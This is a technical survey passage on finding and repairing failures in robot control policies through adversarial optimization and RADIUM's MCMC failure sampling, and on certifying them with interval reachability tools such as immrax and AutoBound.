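Dawson and Fan's 2022 planner treats the choice of θ as a game. The planner chooses θ, and an adversary then chooses the φ that makes the plan go as badly as possible. J is minus the smooth robustness plus a small penalty for fuel. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw eight random settings of φ.
2. Adjust θ by gradient descent to minimize the average J over the stored settings.
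3. Hold θ fixed and adjust φ by gradient ascent to maximize J.
4. Add this φ, the counterexample, to the stored settings and return to step 2. Stop when the search finds the same φ twice in a row, or after ten rounds.

The test case is a chaser satellite that has to meet a target satellite in orbit. The chaser must eventually come within 0.1 m of the target, but it must not come within 2 m until its speed is below 0.1 m/s. A harder mission also requires the chaser to spend at least ten seconds between 2 and 3 m from the target. θ contains the waypoints of the path and the gains of the controller that follows it, and φ is the uncertain starting position and velocity.

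The main comparison was with a planner that uses 64 random settings and no counterexamples. In each of 50 trials, Dawson and Fan checked the finished plan against an adversarial φ:

| | With counterexamples | With 64 random settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures in the basic mission | 3 of 50 | 14 of 50 |
| Average planning time, basic mission | 53.7 s | 114.3 s |
| Failures in the harder mission | 4 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
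| Average planning time, harder mission | 194.2 s | more than twice as long |

The typical trial needed only two counterexamples on top of the eight random settings, and those ten settings worked better than 64 random ones. Mixed-integer optimization can in principle guarantee finding a plan if one exists, but it couldn't solve even one instance to optimality within an hour. On the harder mission, it found any plan within 1,000 seconds in only 16 of 50 trials.

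The gradient-based planner has no such guarantee. Its search for φ is local, and the six uncertain starting values form a box with 64 corners, so the search can easily stop at a corner that isn't the worst. A positive margin against the φ it found doesn't rule out a worse φ elsewhere in the box. The satellite's motion is almost linear, which probably makes the gradients unusually reliable.

### Why one counterexample is a poor guide to repair

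Suppose a drone flies down a corridor and a gust can push it towards either wall. A search for the worst gust finds one towards the left wall. If an optimizer repairs the policy against this gust alone, the drone may fly closer to the right wall, so a gust to the right that used to be harmless now causes a crash. The 2022 planner reduces this problem by keeping its old counterexamples, but each of them was the worst case for an earlier design and may be harmless to the current one.

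Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, found this kind of false reassurance in practice. They optimized drone formations and power grids with a method that alternates gradient descent on θ with gradient ascent on φ, then tested each finished design on 100,000 random settings. Every failure the method had predicted appeared to be repaired, but the random tests still showed a long tail of failures. Training on random settings gave the same false reassurance.

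Searching for a single worst case can miss other failures. According to MIT News' *MIT engineers are on a failure-finding mission*, conventional searches of a power grid identified one line as the most vulnerable. Dawson and Fan's sampling method found that the whole grid could black out if a second line also failed.

### A distribution over failures

The sampling method became RADIUM, which Dawson and colleagues extended in 2024 to robots that use cameras. It draws samples of φ from a distribution that favours settings that are both likely and harmful:

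p_fail(φ) ∝ p(φ) · exp(−[J* − J(θ, φ)]₊)

Here p(φ) is the model of the environment, J* is the cost at which a run counts as a failure, and the bracket is the amount by which the run falls short of J*. If J exceeds J*, the bracket is roughly zero, though RADIUM smooths it, which lets the exponent rise to at most 1. The 2023 version used p(φ)·exp(J), with no threshold.

Suppose a gust g comes from a standard normal distribution, positive to the right and negative to the left, and the drone crashes if the gust is 3 or stronger in either direction. Let J = 4|g| and J* = 12. This table gives the logarithm of each weight, up to a constant:

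| Gust strength | Log likelihood | 2024 score | 2023 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −12 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −6 | 6 |
| 3 | −4.5 | −4.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | −8 | −8 | 8 |
| 5 | −12.5 | −12.5 | 7.5 |

The 2023 version gives the most weight to a gust of 4, although a gust of 3 also causes a crash and has 33 times the probability density. With the threshold, the weight peaks at 3, the mildest gust that crashes the drone. Adaptive stress testing also balances likelihood against failure, but it looks for the single best-scoring sequence. A sampler that works well returns gusts near both −3 and 3, so a repair has to deal with both walls.

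The scale of J still matters. If the engineer halves both J and J*, the 2024 weight peaks at a gust of 2, which doesn't cause a crash. RADIUM therefore doesn't sample exactly from the distribution of settings given that the robot fails, and a tester has to check which samples are failures.

A sampler that starts in calm weather may never reach the failures, so RADIUM introduces the cost gradually, a technique called tempering. It multiplies the bracket by a factor τ that rises from 0 to almost 1 over the rounds. At τ = 0 the distribution is just p(φ). In the example, the peaks are at gusts of ±1 when τ = 0.25, ±2 when τ = 0.5 and ±3 when τ = 0.75, so the population of samples can split early, while the two peaks are still close together. The evidence that tempering matters in practice is fairly weak, because Dawson and Fan found in 2023 that none of their problems needed it.

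### Alternating between failure and repair

RADIUM treats repair as sampling too. Given n predicted failures φ₁ to φₙ, it draws policies from

p_repair(θ) ∝ p(θ) · exp(−average of [J(θ, φᵢ) − J*]₊)

where p(θ) favours policies close to the original one. Only runs above the threshold count against a policy. Finding the most probable θ would be the same as retraining the policy on the failures with a penalty for moving far from the original, but RADIUM keeps a whole population of candidates.

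The algorithm starts with random populations of φ and θ, often five or ten of each. In every round, it increases τ, updates the policies against the current failures, and then updates the failures against the new policies, so the failures stay relevant as the policies change. At the end, it returns the best policy and the latest set of φ that attack it.

To draw the samples, RADIUM uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that take random steps through the space of settings so that, in the long run, they visit each region in proportion to its probability. Its gradient-based version is the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. From the current φ, the algorithm proposes

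φ′ = φ + s · ∇log p_fail(φ) + noise

where s is the step size and the noise is Gaussian with variance 2s. It then accepts φ′ with probability

min(1, [p_fail(φ′) · q(φ | φ′)] / [p_fail(φ) · q(φ′ | φ)])

Here q(b | a) is the probability density of proposing b from a. If the algorithm rejects φ′, it stays at φ. The q terms correct for the gradient's bias toward uphill proposals, which would otherwise lead to too many samples near the peaks.

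Suppose the current gust is 1, with τ = 1 and s = 0.1. The gradient is 3 (−1 from the likelihood and 4 from the cost), so the gradient term shifts the proposal by 0.3. If the noise adds 0.2, the proposed gust is 1.5. This gust has 3.95 times the weight of the current one, and the q terms contribute a factor of 0.27. The product is 1.07, which is above 1, so the algorithm accepts the proposed gust.

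The same step protects the search from bad gradients. If the simulator wrongly returned a gradient of 50, the proposal would land at a gust of 6.2. The acceptance probability would be about e⁻⁶³, so the sampler would almost certainly stay where it was. Plain gradient ascent has no such check. The sampler's long-run distribution stays correct even when the gradients are wrong, as long as both q terms use the same gradient function, but poor proposals waste runs.

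If the gradient is zero everywhere, the proposal is φ plus noise. The q terms cancel, and the algorithm becomes random-walk Metropolis–Hastings, a standard method that uses only the value of J. In the example, the same noise would take the random walk from 1 to 1.2 instead of 1.5. Dawson and colleagues used random-walk Metropolis–Hastings as RADIUM's gradient-free version, so comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the gradient.

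Some of the measured benefit of gradients may come from two other choices in the comparison. Only the gradient-based version finished with a period of plain gradient descent, which Dawson and Fan had found in 2023 could noticeably improve the final cost. Both versions also used the same step size, although the best size for a random walk is usually different from the best size for a gradient-based method.

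### Results in twelve environments

Dawson and colleagues tested RADIUM in 12 simulated environments. In six of them the robot or grid uses no camera. In the other six, a neural network acts on rendered images. Differentiation made each rollout between 1.1 and 4.7 times slower:

| Problem | Entries in θ | Entries in φ | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robots searching for hiding robots, two sizes | 60 and 120 | 100 and 200 | 2.3–2.4 times |
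| Drone formation in wind, two sizes | 30 and 100 | 1,280 | 1.1–1.7 times |
| Power grid, two sizes | 32 and 98 | 20 and 80 | 1.3–1.4 times |
| Car on a highway, with camera | 64,000 | 20 | 2.5 times |
| Car at an intersection, with camera | 64,000 | 30 | 3.0 times |
| Drone among obstacles, with camera, two versions | 84,000 | 12 | 4.5–4.7 times |
| Grasping a box or a mug, with camera | 266,000 | 4 | 1.1 times |

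They compared both versions of RADIUM with three other methods. One uses gradient descent on a fixed set of random settings. Another alternates gradient descent with gradient ascent, much like the 2022 planner. The third, Learning to Collide, uses black-box reinforcement learning to search for failures. They measured the failure rate of each method's policy on 1,000 new random settings and repeated everything with four random seeds.

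Gradients clearly helped on the tasks without cameras. The gradient-based methods had lower failure rates and costs than the gradient-free ones, and each version of RADIUM did better than the other methods in its group. The results were much more mixed on the tasks with cameras. Alternating gradient descent and ascent was no better than Learning to Collide. Both versions of RADIUM reached low failure rates, but the gradient-based version did better than the gradient-free one on only some tasks.

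Dawson and colleagues suggest that the image gradients were often poor. Moving a car by a centimetre can change a pixel from grey car to black road, but the derivative of the pixel's colour is zero on both sides of the edge. As with brake fade, differentiating only the branch that ran misses the jump. Dawson and colleagues think the accept-or-reject step explains why RADIUM performed better than plain gradient descent with these gradients.

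The size of φ may also have contributed. The camera problems have at most 30 environment parameters, whereas the wind in the formation problem has 1,280. A random step in 12 dimensions has a reasonable chance of making things worse for the robot, so a gradient helps less. The problems differed in both the cameras and the number of parameters, so the experiments can't separate the two effects.

All methods received the same number of samples, not the same amount of time. On the camera drone, a gradient-free search could make more than four times as many runs as the gradient-based one in the same time, because it didn't have to differentiate. In the 2023 experiments, the gradient-based sampler converged more than twice as fast when measured in samples, but computing gradients typically made it two to three times slower to run. Its advantage can therefore disappear on easier problems when measured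 in time. Dawson and Fan found that the advantage was larger in higher dimensions, where engineers would most want it.

### The model car

The main hardware test used a one-tenth-scale race car with slower cars ahead of it. Its policy combines a planned path, a controller that brakes for cars in front, and a neural network that steers and accelerates based on images from a depth camera. A failure that RADIUM predicted for the original policy also happened on the real car, and the repaired policy avoided a crash in the new worst case RADIUM found for it.

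For a fairer comparison, Dawson and colleagues then tested both policies on random settings:

| Policy | Failures in simulation | Failures on the real car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 4.4% of 1,000 | 5 of 20 |
| Repaired | 0.6% of 1,000 | 1 of 20 |

The failure rate on the real car fell from 25% to 5%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because each policy had only 20 runs. If the two policies were equally safe and six of the 40 runs failed, the repaired policy would have at most one of those failures about 9% of the time. The improvement in simulation is far too large to be due to chance.

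The simulator also clearly underestimated the original policy's failure rate. If the true rate were 4.4%, only about one in 700 sets of 20 runs would have five or more failures. RADIUM can still improve a policy in these conditions, because the repair changed the failure rate in the direction the simulator predicted.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Dawson and colleagues prove that the Langevin sampler gets close to its target distribution in a number of steps that grows roughly as d², where d is the number of entries in θ or φ, whichever is larger. The proof requires J to be smooth, meaning that some constant L limits how fast its gradient can change. The logarithm of p(φ) must also curve downwards at a rate m greater than L, at least outside a ball of radius R.

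Rigid contact breaks the smoothness condition, because the gradient of J can change abruptly when two bodies touch, so there is no finite L. The RADIUM paper acknowledges this exception. Smoothing J restores a finite L, but it can be very large. For example, replacing the jump in stopping distance caused by brake fade with a logistic curve of width 0.1 m/s gives an L of about 27. A normal distribution of speeds then satisfies m > L only if its standard deviation is below 0.19 m/s.

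Even for smooth problems, the theorem's guarantee applies mainly where there is little need for RADIUM's diversity. If p(φ) is normal, its logarithm curves at the same rate m everywhere. Since J can cancel at most L of that curvature, the condition m > L forces the failure distribution to have a single peak. The drone in the corridor can't satisfy this condition because it has failures on both sides. When there is only one peak, gradient ascent would also find it.

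Other distributions can have several peaks inside the ball. For these, the full bound that Dawson and Fan gave in 2023 contains a factor of e^(40LR²), which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ when LR² = 1. The bound still grows polynomially with d, but the number of steps it guarantees can be far more than any computer could run.

Without smoothness, the accept-or-reject step still ensures that the sampler converges eventually, under weak conditions. This gives no indication of how long it takes. Recent work has improved the theory for functions with kinks:

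- Johnston, Lytras and colleagues (2025), in *The Performance Of The Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm Without Smoothness Assumptions*, prove error bounds for a Langevin sampler without an accept-or-reject step, on targets that need be neither smooth nor single-peaked.
- *MASLA* (2025) keeps the accept-or-reject step and replaces the gradient with a generalized derivative that also has a value at kinks.
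- *Spectral Gap of Metropolis Algorithms for Non-smooth Distributions under Isoperimetry* (2026) analyses the random walk and the Langevin sampler when the log density is a smooth function plus one that may have kinks but has a limited slope.

The last of these conditions could cover a cost function whose slope changes suddenly when a foot touches the ground, but not one whose value jumps when the foot misses a step. None of these results is specific to robot simulators, so someone would still have to check the conditions for each simulator.

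Gradients can also go wrong in smooth simulations. In *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a chain of masses and springs in single precision, the number format that graphics processors commonly use. After 80 steps, the cost differed from a double-precision run by at most about 0.02%. But the two gradients pointed in different directions (the cosine of the angle between them was 0.79), and the gap grew with longer runs. This was one small test system, but RADIUM's search problem has 1,000 time steps, so its gradients are worth checking in the same way.

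The 2024 paper also contains a formula for the distribution of the repaired policies. The derivation treats the failure and repair steps as the two conditional distributions of one joint distribution. This is possible only if the ratio of the two conditionals splits into a factor that depends on θ and a factor that depends on φ. Here the ratio contains e^(J* − J), so J would have to be the sum of a term in θ and a term in φ. The same φ would then be worst for every policy, whereas RADIUM is for problems where the worst φ depends on the policy.

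### The cost of rewriting a simulator

Gradient-based RADIUM needs derivatives through the robot's motion, its policy and, for camera tasks, the rendering of images. CARLA, a widely used driving simulator built on the game engine Unreal, doesn't provide them, so Dawson and colleagues wrote their own simulator and a basic renderer in JAX.

RADIUM's renderer describes each object by a signed distance function, which gives the distance from any point to the object's surface. To colour a pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera until it hits a surface, where the distance is zero. It uses this zero-distance condition to approximate the derivative of the hit point, instead of differentiating every step along the ray. The engineer can also blur the scene to make the gradients smoother. The images are much simpler than CARLA's, so a policy's failures on them may not match its failures on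 realistic images.

The physics is sometimes simple as well. In a 2023 experiment, a robot arm has to push a bottle aside without knocking it over. The simulator treats the bottle as a cylinder and checks only whether the push is strong enough to move it and whether the bottle would tip. This avoids simulating the contact over time, but it can't predict failures where the bottle catches on a bump in the table. The repaired policy still worked on the real arm.

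An engineer who only wants to find failures may not need the renderer's derivatives. Dawson and colleagues cite an earlier method, KING, that skips the rendering step when it computes gradients and still generates dangerous traffic scenarios. Without those derivatives, however, the method couldn't repair a policy that relies on images.

More tools are available now than when Dawson and colleagues did this work. They have released their simulators, and the 2025 journal version of their paper covers driving and manipulation. Aljalbout and colleagues list Warp, Taichi, JAX and PyTorch as frameworks that can generate the code for the reverse pass, so few engineers have to derive it by hand. But support is still patchy. According to Shu and colleagues, the physics engine Newton offers derivatives for some of its solvers, but not for MuJoCo Warp, its version of the popular MuJoCo simulator.

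Progress on realistic images has been faster. *UNDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) connects Unreal Engine 5 to Mitsuba, a renderer that supports derivatives. Unreal produces the images, and software builds a matching scene in Mitsuba to work out how the colours on an object's surface should change to fool a vision system. In one test, the resulting patterns reduced a network's classification accuracy from 100% to 9.5%. *UNDREAM* computes gradients for the object's surface but not for the motion of the cars, so RADIUM couldn't use them to find how another driver would have to swerve to cause a failure.

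*GRaD-Nav* (2025) is closer to what RADIUM needs. It combines differentiable drone dynamics with Gaussian splatting, which builds a realistic scene out of many small coloured blobs. It is designed to train drones rather than to find failures. Shu and colleagues know of no systematic study of gradients that pass through both a physics simulator and a renderer, so it is unclear how reliable such gradients are.

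A tester can partly check a rewritten simulator by replaying the failures found in it on the original simulator. This takes one run per failure and exposes false alarms. It doesn't expose failures that occur only in the original, which are more dangerous than false alarms.

Black-box methods avoid the rewriting. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes tests of a commercial self-driving truck system in which plain random sampling found no failures. Adaptive stress testing found some, and a sampler based on diffusion models found failures that were more likely and more varied, but it needed more computation. Finding varied failures, the main reason RADIUM uses sampling, therefore doesn't require gradients. Rewriting a good closed simulator makes sense mainly if φ has hundreds of entries or the engineer also wants gradients for repair.

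### Failures that the sampler never visits

RADIUM can find some failures and miss others. In the corridor example with τ = 1, the gusts at −3 and 3 each have about 1,800 times the weight of the calm air between them, so a sampler that takes small steps rarely crosses from one side to the other. RADIUM relies on running several samplers in parallel. If each is equally likely to go left or right, the chance that they all land on the same side is 6% with five samplers and 0.2% with ten.

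Less accessible failures are much easier to miss. If a sampler has a 5% chance of reaching some dangerous region, ten independent samplers all miss it 60% of the time. The repair step then gets no information about that region, and the final list of failures looks just as it would if the region were safe.

The 1,000 random tests are a useful independent check because RADIUM didn't choose them. By the 3/N rule, a policy that passes all of them could still fail in up to 0.3% of runs. Dawson and Fan list the need for a known p(φ) as a notable limitation. An error in p(φ) affects the search as well as the 0.3% bound, since RADIUM gives little weight to failures that are very unlikely under p(φ).

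## immrax: guaranteed bounds from a traced program

Interval analysis covers every setting of φ in a range, however unlikely, so it can't miss a dangerous region there as RADIUM's samplers can. Its errors are false alarms, which occur when the over-approximation includes dangerous states that the robot never reaches. *immrax* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024) is a toolbox that applies interval analysis to JAX code. The engineer writes the robot's dynamics as ordinary numerical code, and immrax transforms that code into a program that computes bounds.

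### Replacing every operation

The basic function in immrax is `natif`, short for natural inclusion function. It traces the engineer's code into a jaxpr, JAX's recorded list of basic operations, which are called primitives. immrax then replaces each number with an interval and each primitive with a rule that returns the smallest interval containing all its possible results. For sine on [1, 2], the rule must return [0.84, 1], because sine reaches its maximum of 1 between the endpoints, where its values are only 0.84 and 0.91. If every rule is correct, each recorded value lies in its interval as long as the values before it do, so the final bound is also correct.

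Harapanahalli and colleagues test this on a function with two inputs and two outputs:

y₁ = (x₁ + x₂)², y₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂

Both inputs lie in [−0.1, 0.1]. Slightly simplified, the trace and its ranges are:

| Operation | Range |
| --- | --- |
| s = x₁ + x₂ | [−0.2, 0.2] |
| y₁ = s² | [0, 0.04] |
| p = x₁ · x₂ | [−0.01, 0.01] |
| q = 2 · p | [−0.02, 0.02] |
| y₂ = s + q | [−0.22, 0.22] |

The range for y₁ is exact because the rule for squares excludes negative values. If the programmer had written s · s, the multiplication rule would have returned [−0.04, 0.04].

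The true range of y₂ is [−0.18, 0.22], so the computed lower bound of −0.22 is too low. Reaching it would require s = −0.2, which occurs only when both inputs are −0.1, and q = −0.02, which requires inputs of opposite sign. As with the two identical cars, interval arithmetic treats s and q as unrelated. Factoring helps here too. In the form 2(x₁ + 0.5)(x₂ + 0.5) − 0.5, each input occurs only once, and the bound is 2 · [0.4, 0.6] · [0.4, 0.6] − 0.5, which is exactly [−0.18, 0.22]. However, a robot's equations rarely have such a convenient form.

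### Bounding the derivatives

immrax can also bound the same function using automatic differentiation. If X is the box of inputs and c is a point in it, the mean value theorem implies that f(x) lies in f(c) + Df(X)·(X − c) for every x in X, where Df(X) contains a range for each derivative. immrax gets these ranges by using JAX to turn f into a program that computes Df, then using `natif` to trace and bound that program.

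In the example, both derivatives of y₁ are 2(x₁ + x₂), which lies in [−0.4, 0.4]. The derivatives of y₂ are 1 + 2x₂ and 1 + 2x₁, which both lie in [0.8, 1.2]. At the centre, c = (0, 0), both outputs are zero. Each input can differ from the centre by 0.1, so y₁ lies within 2 · 0.4 · 0.1 = 0.08 of zero, and y₂ within 2 · 1.2 · 0.1 = 0.24.

immrax also has a "mixed" version that changes one input at a time. While x₁ moves away from the centre, x₂ is still zero, so the derivative of y₂ with respect to x₁ is exactly 1. Only the second move, in x₂, needs the range [0.8, 1.2]. The bound on y₂ is then 0.1 + 0.12 = 0.22.

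| Method | y₁ | y₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True range | [0, 0.04] | [−0.18, 0.22] |
| Natural | [0, 0.04] | [−0.22, 0.22] |
| Jacobian-based | [−0.08, 0.08] | [−0.24, 0.24] |
| Mixed, calculated by hand | [−0.06, 0.06] | [−0.22, 0.22] |

For the mixed version, Harapanahalli and colleagues report [−0.24, 0.24] for y₂, probably because of a slip in their code. The code multiplies `x[1]` by `x[2]`, but Python counts from zero and the array has only two entries. JAX uses the last entry when an index is too large, instead of raising an error, so the program computes x₁ + x₂ + 2x₂². All three published ranges for y₂ fit this function. The slip is harmless here, but it shows that immrax bounds the program as written, even if the engineer meant to write a different one.

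Derivatives don't help in this example, but they often do when the box is small. Drake's tutorial uses the system −x + x³. For x in [0.45, 0.55], its natural bound is [−0.459, −0.284], its Jacobian-based bound is [−0.395, −0.355], and its true range is [−0.384, −0.359]. As x rises, −x falls and x³ grows, so their changes partly cancel. The derivative, −1 + 3x², combines the two effects before immrax multiplies by the uncertainty in x.

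The same cancellation is essential for robots with controllers. Suppose that a position error e changes at the rate 3w + u, where w is a wind between −1 and 1, and that the controller measures the wind and applies u = −e − 3w. At e = 1, the error falls at rate 1 whatever the wind. The natural bound on the rate is [−7, 5], because it treats the wind and the controller's response as unrelated. The derivative with respect to w is 3 − 3 = 0, so the Jacobian-based bound gives exactly −1. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) applies this idea to neural network controllers. The method adds up the effects of the robot and the network before separating those that raise a variable from those that lower it.

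Older tools left much of this work to the user. *TIRA* (Meyer, Devonport and Arcak, 2019) presents a Matlab library, most of whose methods require the user to supply bounds on the derivatives. One method can estimate the bounds it needs by sampling, but the result then has no formal guarantee.

### One trajectory of bounds

For a robot moving in continuous time, f gives the rate of change of the state, so a bound on f is not yet a bound on where the robot goes. immrax gets there with an embedding system, which has two variables for every state variable, a lower and an upper bound. Together they describe a box that moves and changes size over time:

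- The upper bound of xᵢ changes at the highest rate that fᵢ can have on the face of the box where xᵢ equals its upper bound.
- The lower bound of xᵢ changes at the lowest rate that fᵢ can have on the opposite face.

The inclusion function supplies these rates, though it may overestimate them. A trajectory can leave the box only by crossing a face, and each face moves outwards at least as fast as any trajectory touching it. One run of the embedding system therefore encloses every trajectory that starts in the box, for any disturbance within its range. Alavi and colleagues mention this embedding for systems that aren't monotone, but the engineer no longer has to work out which interactions raise each variable.

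For a monotone system, the result can be the smallest box that contains the reachable set. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) notes that boxes do badly when the dynamics rotate them. A mass on a spring does exactly this. In suitable units, its position x and velocity v satisfy dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −x, and each trajectory is a circle in the plane of x and v. Suppose the box starts at the origin with half-width a in position and b in velocity. The rules above give

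da/dt = b, db/dt = a

If both half-widths start at 0.1, they grow as 0.1·eᵗ. After one full oscillation, which takes 2π seconds, every real trajectory is back where it started, but the box is 535 times as wide.

The box grows because the true set is a square that turns, and an upright box has to expand to contain its corners. The method then treats every point in the larger box as reachable, including the added ones, so the box grows again. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. Friction reduces it but doesn't necessarily remove it. With dv/dt = −x − 2v, every true trajectory converges to the origin, but the box eventually grows by about half every second.

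Meyer and colleagues defend using boxes because they are simple. Two lists of numbers describe a box completely, and the overlap of two boxes is another box. The work of computing a box also grows slowly with the number of state variables.

### Splitting the starting box

An engineer can tighten the result by dividing the starting box into smaller ones, bounding each separately and combining the results. Harapanahalli and colleagues did this for a simulated vehicle that a neural network steers past an obstacle. The vehicle has four state variables (two for position, plus heading and speed), so cutting each range into six gives 6⁴ = 1,296 boxes. They compared immrax with ReachMM, their earlier tool, using Euler's method in both:

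| Boxes | ReachMM | immrax, ordinary processor | immrax, graphics processor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.048 s | 0.011 s | 0.018 s |
| 81 | 3.44 s | 0.63 s | 0.031 s |
| 1,296 | 55.8 s | 11.1 s | 0.198 s |

These times exclude compilation. For 1,296 boxes, immrax is about five times faster than ReachMM on an ordinary processor, and running it on the graphics processor makes it another 56 times faster. This took little extra work because the function that computes the bounds is an ordinary JAX function, which JAX can run on many inputs in parallel. A more accurate integration method took 1.13 seconds on the graphics processor. A single box was enough to certify that the vehicle avoids the obstacle, so splitting it only tightened the bounds.

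The computation needed for splitting grows quickly with the number of state variables. A six-joint arm has twelve, and dividing the range of each into six pieces would make about 2.2 billion boxes, which would take nearly four days at the speed of the vehicle test. Splitting also doesn't stop the wrapping effect. For the mass on a spring, each smaller box still becomes 535 times as wide.

### Sets that turn with the robot

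The same laboratory has since replaced the upright box. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings*, describe a set by the inequalities

lower ≤ α·(x − c) ≤ upper

where c is a point following one simulated trajectory and α is a matrix. If α is the identity matrix, the set is an upright box. They let α change over time at the rate −α·Df(c), which automatic differentiation supplies. For a linear system, α·(x − c) then stays constant along every trajectory, so the bounds don't have to grow at all. In the spring example, the square turns with the trajectories and keeps its size. In a nonlinear system, only the part of the motion that the linear model misses can make the bounds grow, and immrax computes a range for that part.

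A test on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable system that settles into a repeating cycle, took 7.6 milliseconds after compilation. The computed set returned narrow enough to pass entirely through the starting set, which verified that the cycle is stable. A version that uses ellipsoids took 18.6 seconds to follow a simple robot arm for ten simulated seconds, because it solves an optimization problem at each of 1,000 time steps.

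*Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling* (Gould, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2025) keeps intervals but adds redundant variables. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and an extra variable, s = x₁ + x₂, lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. On the face where x₁ = 1, x₂ equals s − 1, which is at most −0.5, so the method can ignore three quarters of that face. On the Van der Pol oscillator, increasing the extra variables from two to six reduced the size of the final bound from 29.4 to 1.7, and each calculation took about 0.03 seconds.

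Another test used a line of vehicles following a leader past an obstacle. The refined bounds were tight enough to show that the vehicles were safe, but plain boxes were not, because they overlapped the obstacle. With six vehicles, the refined method took 2.0 seconds, compared with 5.6 for CORA, an established Matlab toolbox that uses more complex shapes. With twelve vehicles and 48 state variables, the refined method took 35 seconds and CORA took 13.

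Plain boxes still fail badly on some robots. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) compares immrax on a simulated quadrotor against the paper's own tool, which carries polynomials as well as intervals. immrax was slightly faster, but its sets were much looser. In up to 95% of cases they grew until the numbers overflowed to infinity, which gives a bound that is valid but can't verify anything. Even splitting each starting box into 64 pieces left the bounds very loose. Shen and Chou describe immrax as a tool for interval propagation, so they probably didn't test the turning sets or the extra variables.

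### Designing a controller with the bounds

Because a JAX program computes the bounds, an engineer can differentiate them. The derivatives are those of the interval's upper end, lower end and width, since an interval as a whole has no ordinary derivative. Dawson and Fan's optimizer improved a design's average cost, and certification was a separate, later step. With immrax, an optimizer can adjust θ to improve the guaranteed bounds directly.

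Harapanahalli and colleagues used this to swing a pendulum from hanging to upright when the motor's torque may be off by up to 2%. θ consists of a planned torque for each time step and two feedback gains. The optimizer minimizes the torques, the gains and the width of the bounds. It also has to bring the whole range of possible states to within 5° of upright and 0.1 radians per second of rest, and keep it there. Automatic differentiation is used both to bound the dynamics at each step and to compute how each torque affects the final bounds, which the optimizer needs.

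Setting up and compiling the problem took 147.91 seconds, and solving it took 2.60 seconds. The long compilation is worthwhile if the engineer wants to solve many similar problems, but not for a single one. The solution met its constraints to within 0.00014, so the final range could extend outside the target by that much. An engineer who needs a strict guarantee can aim for a slightly smaller target.

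*Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots* (Madabushi, Harapanahalli and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a simulated two-legged walker, whose velocity jumps when a foot lands. The analysis starts with an ellipsoid of states just after a step and follows them until the foot has landed in every case. It then bounds the states that the impact can produce. If these all fit inside the starting ellipsoid, the same bounds apply to every later step, so the walker stays within the computed set forever.

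For this four-variable model, the calculation took 19.56 seconds, including 4.55 for compilation. On a similar walker, a sum-of-squares method had taken 17.7 minutes and a method based on partial differential equations about 36 hours, though Madabushi and colleagues caution that the figures aren't directly comparable. They also used gradients to tune the controller, which made the verified set 4.25 times larger. The method works only if the condition for a foot landing is linear in the state variables. They met this requirement by using the tangent of the leg's angle instead of the angle, but a suitable change of variables may not exist for other robots.

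### What the code has to look like

immrax needs the dynamics as JAX code. As with RADIUM, someone has to rewrite a closed simulator, or one written in C++, before using it. Every operation in the trace also needs a bounding rule. The 2024 toolbox had rules for arithmetic, powers, sines, cosines, square roots and matrix products, among others. A single operation without a rule prevents `natif` from bounding the whole function until someone writes one.

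The trace also has to contain both sides of every branch, as the brake-fade example showed. The immrax documentation lists a function that combines several ranges into one, which an engineer can use to merge the two sides by hand.

Even then, a Jacobian-based bound can be wrong if the function jumps. One example is `stop` with brake fade, for b = 5 and v between 10 and 11. At v = 10.5 the brakes haven't faded yet, and the car stops in 11.0 m. The derivative with respect to v is at most 2.75 on either side of the branch, so the Jacobian-based upper bound is 11.0 + 2.75 · 0.5 ≈ 12.4 m. But at 11 m/s the car needs 15.1 m. The derivatives are correct on each side but don't account for the jump between them. The natural bound, which covers both sides, correctly gives [10, 15.1]. The embedding system also requires a rate of change without jumps, which is why the walker needed a separate treatment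 of impacts.

immrax is now available from Python's standard package index, as release 0.3.8. The instructions in an older version of its repository were to copy the code and install it by hand. Its developers describe the test suite as useful but "not yet comprehensive". This is a weakness in a proof tool, because one faulty rule can invalidate every bound that depends on it. The 2024 version also left rounding errors out of its bounds, and none of the experiments above accounts for the error introduced by the time steps.

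## Tighter bounds: Taylor remainders, neural networks and camera images

An interval records the range of a quantity but not how the quantity depends on the robot's starting state, which is why plain boxes like immrax's can grow quickly. A polynomial can record that dependence, so a tool that carries one through the computation needs an interval only for the part the polynomial misses, which is often small.

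### A polynomial plus a guaranteed remainder

Streeter and Dillon (2022), in *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series*, introduced AutoBound, a JAX tool that does this for a single function. It starts from a Taylor polynomial, which approximates a function near a point x₀ using the function's derivatives there. The user chooses a range of inputs and an order k. AutoBound then returns an interval I such that, for every x in the range, f(x) lies in

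(Taylor polynomial of degree k − 1) + I·(x − x₀)ᵏ

For f(x) = x⁴ with x₀ = 0, k = 2 and x between −r and r, the polynomial is zero because the value and slope of x⁴ are both zero at x = 0. The remaining step is to find an interval I for which x⁴ always lies in I·x².

The classical method bounds the second derivative, which is 12y² at a point y. By Taylor's theorem, x⁴ equals ½·12y²·x² = 6y²·x² for some y between 0 and x. The theorem doesn't specify y, so the method bounds 6y² over all y from −r to r, which gives I = [0, 6r²].

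AutoBound instead splits x⁴ into x²·x². One factor stays as the x² in the formula, and the other lies in [0, r²], so I = [0, r²]. This is the tightest possible interval. The classical range is six times wider because it allows y to be anywhere between 0 and x, whereas the y in Taylor's theorem has to satisfy 6y² = x² and is therefore always about 0.41 times x.

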